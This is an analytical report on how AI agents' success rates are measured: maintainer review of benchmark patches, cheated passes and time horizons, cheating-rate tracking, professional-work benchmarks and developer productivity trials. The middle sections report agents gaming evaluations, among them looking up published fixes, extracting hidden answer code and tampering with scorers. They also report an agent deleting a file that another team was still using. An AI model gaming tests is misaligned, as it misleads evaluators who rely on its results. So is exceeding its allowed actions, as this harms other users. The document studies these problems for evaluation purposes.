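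Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were too strict. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which their projects had accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

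The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. The acceptance rate for AI changes has to be compared with that 68%.

METR reports that the models' average success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. When METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 68%, the gap shrank to 24.2 points. The correction therefore raised the acceptance rate by 10.7 points, so the rate must have been about 23% before it and 33% after it. The test-based rate was therefore about 58%.

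| Success criterion | AI changes | Human-written changes | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 58% | 100% | 58% |
| Maintainer rates it at least 80% finished | 34% | 85% | 40% |
| Maintainer would accept it | 23% | 68% | 33% |

All of the human-written changes pass the tests, so the correction leaves the test-based rate unchanged. In the other two rows, METR counted every AI change that failed the tests as a failure without asking a maintainer. This could underrate the models, because tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in the study. METR found valid solutions among the 31 failed changes for only 1 of 27 issues, and allowing for them made little difference to the results.

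### What the correction assumes

The table's rates include changes that failed the tests. Among AI changes that passed, the maintainers accepted about 40% (23/58). Without a human comparison, this would suggest that 60% were not good enough. Dividing by 0.68 to account for the human comparison gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 58%, so about 42% fell short, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

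Dividing by the human rate is correct if maintainers accept good changes 68% of the time, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, about half of the changes that passed the tests would be good, rather than 58%.

The 68% human rate is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The corrected acceptance rate for test-passing AI changes would be about 74% if the human rate were 54%, and 50% if it were 80%.

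The human rate could also be biased in either direction. Maintainers may have recognised some changes already in their projects, which would make the rate too high. They were also reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks, and if their standards had risen since, the rate would be lower than it would have been at the time.

Projects may also differ in how strict they are. After the correction, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so their larger gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

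### How the criterion affects measured progress

The maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to fix the issue. These reasons show some progress that a single success rate would not show. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was hardly higher, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

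Across the five models, the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test-based rate. This is weak evidence that tests exaggerate progress. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes under the tests but only 8 minutes under maintainer review. METR fitted the 8-minute figure to the maintainers' decisions. Even accepted human work passed their review only 68% of the time, so requiring 50% from a model is demanding. METR describes no correction for this, and a corrected horizon would be longer than 8 minutes. Both figures are also uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

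These results concern models released up to September 2025. SWE-bench Verified has since lost some of its standing as a measure of the best models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that flawed tests and contamination, where models have already seen the solutions, limited the benchmark's usefulness.

### Revising a change after feedback

The agents submitted one version of each change and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human developers usually revise their work after review, so the 47 human-written changes were finished, while the AI changes were closer to first drafts. In practice, someone could pass a maintainer's comments back to the agent, which might need only one more instruction to add documentation or follow the project's style.

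METR agrees that the conditions were unequal. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. It claims only that someone who reads a 60% benchmark score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will probably overestimate how useful the agent is without more prompting or human feedback.

One round of revision could close the gap. Suppose maintainers accept 40 of 100 test-passing changes at first, and feedback lets the agent repair half of the other 60. The maintainers would then accept 70, about the same as for human-written changes, but they would have to comment on 60 changes and review each of them again. This differs from pass@k, in which an agent tries again without new information from a person. METR suggests a study comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished change, which would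 include the time spent on revision.

### Three ways to count a cheated pass

In the 2025 study, METR's agent sometimes found the official human fix on GitHub, which hosts both projects. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and has also found it on SWE-bench Verified. METR left its affected runs out of the analysis. When measuring time horizons, METR usually counts cheating as failure, and doing so here would have lowered the 38% success rate.

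An evaluator can count a cheated pass as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audits 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts under the standard prompt, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%, and excluding those attempts gives about 31%.

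The same choice had a much larger effect on a time horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

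| Cheated runs count as | Average success rate in Kouremetis's audit | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 41.5% | over 270 hours |
| Excluded | 31% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Failures | 26.1% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |

In the audit, the highest success rate is 1.6 times the lowest, while METR's highest horizon is about 24 times its lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's November 2026 update suggests, a factor of 24 corresponds to more than 16 months of progress.

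A strong model's horizon is so sensitive because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. If the cheated passes count as successes, the curve stays above 50% throughout the suite, whose longest task takes people 30 hours, so the 270-hour figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. If METR excludes all the cheated runs, it has no results left for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three rules measures what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes the model would have failed those tasks if it hadn't cheated, so it may understate ability. Excluding those attempts assumes the model would have done as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if models cheat most when they are stuck. Counting them as successes is reasonable only if the same trick would work outside the test. For example, a real attacker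 can use any route into a network but cannot look up a published solution for a new target.

METR considered none of the three horizons a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models.

All three treatments also depend on detecting cheating, because a cheated pass that the evaluator misses still counts as a success, even under a rule that counts cheating as failure. In Kouremetis's audit, cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts under the standard prompt, whereas NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cyber benchmark Cybench. Differences in models and tasks may explain part of this gap, but differences in detection probably contribute too. NIST warns that its review tool may have missed cases, and UK AISI describes the cheating rates from its own automated monitor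 as lower bounds.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a separate test of cheating. The test scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for models across the range.

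| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is about one run in the whole test. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, which had a rate of 1.1%, could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

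Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it would not necessarily raise a benchmark score.

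Subtracting a model's cheating rate on the tracker from its success rate elsewhere would therefore be wrong. Even when both rates come from the same runs, they give only a range for the model's honest success rate. Suppose a model passes 70% of its attempts at a benchmark and cheats on 20%. Its honest success rate is 50% if every cheated attempt passed and 70% if every one failed. The success rate it would have if cheating were impossible is even more uncertain. It would be between 50% and 70% in the first case and between 70% and 90% in the second, depending on how many of the cheated tasks the model could solve honestly.

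A cheating rate also depends on the tasks and instructions. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, whose tasks have built-in shortcuts, 13 models cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest warning against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more.

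Seeing other agents' work can matter even more. In experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents with no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. The cheating rate among agents working alone could therefore badly understate the rate in a team.

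Gray Swan's results still help evaluators decide which success rates to check most closely. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same score on a new benchmark, an evaluator would have more reason to suspect Gemini's, especially if the benchmark was easy to exploit. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate in Gray Swan's results does not mean its successful work is usable, because a maintainer may still reject code that an agent wrote honestly and that passes every test.

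## Three success rates for professional work

Most professional work has no automatic tests, so someone has to judge whether an AI system did it well. In autumn 2025, two research groups had people judge AI work from many occupations and got very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated 47.6% of the best model's products as at least as good as a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. A year later, OpenAI reported a third rate, for work inside the company. Without anyone stepping in, its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

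### Where the tasks come from and who judges them

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished product. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the AI's product and the professional's without being told which was which, though Grok's products sometimes identified it by name. The published scores cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, with three attempts per model and three graders for each attempt.

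Most of the 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Trained evaluators and subject experts, rather than actual clients, compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.

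The third rate comes from two OpenAI reports titled *Research acceleration*, published in September and November 2026. The tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers asked their coding agents to do. The November figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | GDPval | RLI | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects, in 23 categories | Requests by OpenAI's researchers |
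| Human time per task | 7 hours on average, estimated by experts | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), reported by freelancers | Estimated, in bands of 2–4 and 4–8 hours |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | An AI classifier, in the September report |
| Success criterion | As good as or better than the professional's product | Meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a client would accept it | Completed without human intervention |
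| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% | none |
| Score in 2026 | none given here for later models | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) | 46% and 35% (October) |

GDPval's 47.6% predates every model in RLI's 2026 results, so the fair comparison is between the two 2025 scores.

### Why the 2025 scores were so far apart

RLI's projects are about four times as long on average. If success falls with length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, quadrupling the length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about three, which would lower a 47.6% success rate to about 23%. Length alone would lower it to 2.5% only if the projects took about 600 hours each. The calculation is rough because METR's curve comes from software tasks, but it suggests that other causes account for much of the difference.

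GDPval and RLI both compare the AI's product with one person's, and neither success criterion is stricter in every case. On GDPval, a product slightly worse than the professional's loses, even if a client would have paid for it. RLI's evaluators fail a product that meets the brief less well than the freelancer's or is of significantly lower quality, so a small lack of polish need not count against it. But an AI product can win on GDPval because the professional's was poor, whereas RLI also requires that a client would accept it.

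The human standard may be higher on RLI, because freelancers chose which past projects to offer and probably chose good ones. On GDPval, a second professional of equal skill would score about 50%, or somewhat more with ties, so 47.6% is close to human parity on these tasks.

Disagreement among judges also pushes GDPval scores towards 50%. Two GDPval experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If the disagreements came from random errors, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A model that truly matched the professionals on 2.5% of tasks would then score about 19%. That figure is probably too high, since experts are more likely to disagree about close contests than about work that is clearly worse.

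RLI's evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because two people who each failed 97.5% of products at random would agree 95% of the time.

The kind of work, including the files it requires, is probably the largest remaining difference. Much of GDPval is documents, spreadsheets and slides, though it has some design files, audio and video. RLI has far more design, animation and audio work, and it leaves out back-end software development because evaluators cannot easily check it on RLI's web platform. Mazeika and colleagues note that AI already did relatively well at software, research and writing, the activities that earlier benchmarks emphasised.

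In 2025, GPT-5 left stray black squares in over half of its PDFs and made serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work carefully, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64% and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Animations and 3D models can go wrong in more ways than office files, and one obvious fault can make a whole project unacceptable.

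Differences in context explain little of the gap, because both benchmarks supply the context for each task. GDPval's requests contain the full context, with up to 17 reference files per task in the 220-task set. RLI's briefs and input files come from the freelancers who did the work, which ensures that they contain enough information. Both benchmarks exclude work that depends on talking to other people.

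Neither paper scored the same products under both criteria, so this division of the gap is an inference. GDPval's experts could test it by scoring their existing products on RLI's scale.

### What RLI's rise in 2026 means

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240.

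Fable 5 therefore completed about 38 projects, compared with six for the best agent in 2025. The 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 21% and 1% to 5%, so chance does not explain the rise. But the new models had stronger supporting software, and the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from it.

Measuring success by dollar value instead of number of projects could give a much lower rate. RLI's projects cost $633 on average, but half of them cost $200 or less. If the 38 completed projects had cost $200 each, they would make up about 5% of the total value of $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the dollar value of completed projects and "autoflation", the percentage by which AI would reduce the cost of the whole set if buyers always chose the cheapest acceptable option.

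An AI with a low success rate can still save time if checking its work is quick. Suppose an expert lets an AI attempt a task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task themselves if the AI failed. An hour is plausible because GDPval's experts needed a little over an hour to grade a comparison.

| Task | AI success rate | Expected human time with AI | Human time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
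| Average GDPval task | 47.6% | 4.7 hours | 7 hours |
| Median RLI project, 2025 | 2.5% | 12.2 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median RLI project, July 2026 | 15.8% | 10.7 hours | 11.5 hours |

Trying the AI first saves an expert time only if the AI's success rate exceeds the time it takes to check its work divided by the time it takes the expert to do the task. For the median RLI project, that ratio is about 9%. On these assumptions, AI went from wasting the expert's time to saving a little, although it still failed on five out of six projects.

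Neither benchmark shows whether AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is before they can start it.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using regular work at their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on a rubric, which lists requirements and gives partial credit.

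A model that scores 65% on a rubric by meeting 65% of the requirements on every task might produce nothing that an employer would accept. Mazeika and colleagues decided against rubrics for RLI because a product could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

### How OpenAI judged its own agents

OpenAI's internal data avoid the problem of artificial tasks because they come from real requests in the company's own systems. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. From 1 August to 18 October, the completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

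According to the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, without timing anyone. OpenAI updated its method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier labels 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 35%, if all 30 uncertain tasks failed, to 58%, if all 30 succeeded.

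The estimates of human time could also be biased. If the classifier is given the agent's work, it may estimate a shorter time for a task that went smoothly than for an equally long task that went badly. Successes would then move into the shorter bands and failures into the longer ones, which would exaggerate how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Requiring the agent to work unaided also lowers the success rate considerably. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If the same was true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks unaided, their success rate with help allowed was more than 26%. The higher figure is more useful to a researcher who can answer an agent's question in a minute, while the unaided rate matters more to someone estimating how much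 research could continue without people.

### Researchers choose which tasks agents get

OpenAI's rate covers only the tasks that researchers handed over, so it depends on which tasks they choose as well as on the agent. Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks, and an agent would succeed on 80% of one half and 10% of the other. Its success rate is 45% if the researchers delegate everything, and 80% if they know which tasks suit the agent and delegate only those.

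Changes in delegation can therefore look like changes in ability. OpenAI acknowledged this, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise in the success rate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, with success rates fixed at the reported 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. Raising monitoring's share of the tasks from 10% to 50% would then raise the overall rate from 30% to 52%, nearly as large an increase as the reported one from 23% to 46%.

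OpenAI's researchers used agents more for monitoring between January and August, according to the September report. But they also delegated more high-level work, which may be harder. The overall effect of this changing mix is unknown, and it would be wrong to conclude that the agents did not improve.

Selection can also make the success rate too low. Starting an agent takes little effort, so researchers may give agents tasks that are unlikely to succeed and that they would never attempt themselves. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher assigned four agents to the same bug and only one fixed it, the success rate per agent would be 25% even though the bug was fixed.

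The rate also does not measure how much work researchers kept for themselves. If they delegated 40% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 18% of all such tasks unaided. Anthropic's measure includes work that was not delegated. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators and success criteria, so they do not show which company's agents are better.

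OpenAI could measure ability without this bias by giving agents a random sample of all its researchers' tasks, including those the researchers would have kept for themselves.

### Naam's comparison with METR's time horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such internal data contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. It compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside a company with the length that METR's chart implies for the same models. The second figure is converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and is not a direct METR measurement.

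The converted horizons, both between six and seven hours, are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 41 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The best model available on 1 September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

According to Naam, the gap exists because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

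OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check with METR's formula. The calculation assumes that each task takes the geometric midpoint of its band, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
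| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute result is close to Naam's estimate but far below the shortest tasks in the data. The calculated 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes if success on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, and 7 minutes if it had been 38%. With a converted horizon of 6.6 hours, the ratio would be 14 in the first case and 60 in the second.

The growth rate also depends on the required success rate. Between March and October, the calculated 80% horizon rose by only about 30%, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. METR's November 2026 update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam's claim of much slower growth therefore relies heavily on the 80% level, where the curve is least certain. Changes in what researchers delegated affect both figures.

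The gap is still large at a 50% success rate. METR's best horizons in November were about 40 hours, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is almost the same as METR's first estimate for GPT-5, in August 2025. By this measure, agents did about as well on OpenAI's delegated work in October 2026 as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks 14 months earlier.

### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

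METR's hours are based on skilled people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be based on researchers who already know it. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If the same factor applied at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours, and Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7.

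However, METR's newcomers may have needed about 80 extra minutes on any task. That would reduce the ratio at 80% success to about 4, but the ratio at 50% would still be 11. Knowing the code can therefore explain most of the gap for short tasks, but perhaps not for long ones.

METR also checks that each of its tasks is possible. Real requests can fail because a file is missing, the agent lacks permission or the idea was wrong. Naam's post lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. If 10% of the delegated tasks in each band were impossible, OpenAI's calculated 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, and no agent could complete more than 80% of the full set.

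The success criteria differ as well. METR scores most results automatically, whereas OpenAI's unaided rate excludes any success that needed human intervention. A stricter criterion can shorten a horizon considerably on the same tasks, as the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench Verified showed.

These differences could together explain the entire 33-fold gap. The gap still supports Naam's more practical point that an employer cannot treat a METR horizon as the length of assignment an AI can be given without checking its work. METR gives a similar warning.

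Better human timings would narrow the uncertainty. OpenAI could ask newcomers and experienced researchers to attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks, record how long each group took, and note which tasks nobody could complete.

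## Trials of AI-assisted programmers and the speed of AI research

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, but this rate does not measure how much faster the researchers worked. In 2025, METR timed experienced programmers working with and without AI and found that AI made them slower, although they believed it had made them faster.

### The 2025 trial

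Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed work their project needed, such as bug fixes, divided into tasks of up to about two hours. The developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task.

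On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. Developers usually recorded their screens, and after each task they reported how long they had worked on it, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

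The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies measured lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Both can rise without any gain in productivity, for example if AI writes longer code or developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The unadjusted ratio of average times gives a 34% increase, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The main analysis corrects for that difference.

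| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time per task | Equivalent speed (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.6 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.6 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.3 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

After the study, the developers thought they had worked about one and a half times as fast as they really had (1.25 divided by 0.84). Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

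Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Some developers also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

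The trial relied on self-reported times, and the developers knew when they were using AI. But they believed that AI was helping, so any bias in their reports would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Becker and colleagues also found a similar slowdown with other measures of time.

### Why these developers were a demanding comparison

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict rules for new contributions. AI might save a newcomer much of the time it takes to learn such code, but these developers already knew it.

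The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well, and the developers reported that the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising to other kinds of programming, and say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up when developers built a very basic web server, a task with no existing code to learn.

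### The 2026 update and the tasks developers held back

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of those developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
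| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial lacked the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

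Random assignment cannot correct for developers withholding tasks, because it gives a fair comparison only for the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 75% on the other three. The total falls from 20 hours to 14.1, a saving of about 30%. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

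This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time. But they would only have to be roughly right about which tasks benefit more than others for the trial to understate the gain.

Unfinished tasks may have added to the bias. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too low, which would understate the gain from AI. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

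METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration". That conclusion depends on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR, because the estimates alone do not rule out a small slowdown.

METR is considering several new trial designs. Paying developers more for a short, intensive trial could persuade more of them to work without AI. Assigning the same fixed tasks to everyone would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. This would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to include, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

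### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Companies have records of how their staff use AI, and these are much cheaper to collect than trial data. METR (2026) tested whether such records could replace a trial, using 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent.

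The ratios for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper limits on the real gain. When METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates, they were usually within a factor of two or three but tended to be too high. The staff's own estimates of their time savings were also lower than the calculated ones.

The time spent with AI is also uncertain. METR measured it by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing a message would add nothing to the total, which would make the ratio too high.

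Another problem is that people do extra work when AI makes it easier. METR asked one staff member about eight pieces of work, and work that person would not otherwise have done accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that extra work had no value, a ratio of 4 would shrink to about 2.1. It presumably had some value, so the real gain would lie between the two.

The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. A trial that times tasks one at a time would miss most of the gain from running agents in parallel. Transcripts can capture that gain, but they leave out everything people did without AI.

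The trial probably understates AI's effect and the transcripts probably overstate it, but the true figure may not lie between the two estimates, because they cover different people and the transcript method counts only work that someone had already chosen to do with AI.

### From time saved to the value of the work

Suppose AI makes half of a project's work five times as fast and does not affect the rest. The project takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of the old time, a speed-up of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. More generally, if AI makes a share s of the old work g times as fast:

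speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

| Share of the old work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |

As AI speeds up part of a project, the remaining work soon takes most of the time. If that part originally took half of the time, the whole project can become at most twice as fast, even if AI reduces that part's time to zero.

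The share has to refer to time spent before AI arrived. METR's study of transcripts gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an agent, four times as fast as by hand. Without AI, the same output would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 2.5. But if coding took up half of the day before AI, the same fourfold gain in coding speed gives an overall speed-up of only 1.6 under the formula.

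METR (2026) explains the difference in a note on how people change their work when AI makes some tasks faster. In one example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and changing code, which takes five hours per change. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. If the engineer still divides the day equally, output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

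| What the comparison measures | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Time needed for the new day's work | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.0 |

The value in the middle row is based on the assumption that the engineer needs both kinds of output, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Measuring the gain on the old day's work understates it, because the engineer can now do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Using the new day's work overstates the gain, because the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes without AI. The estimates fall in this order only if people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time well.

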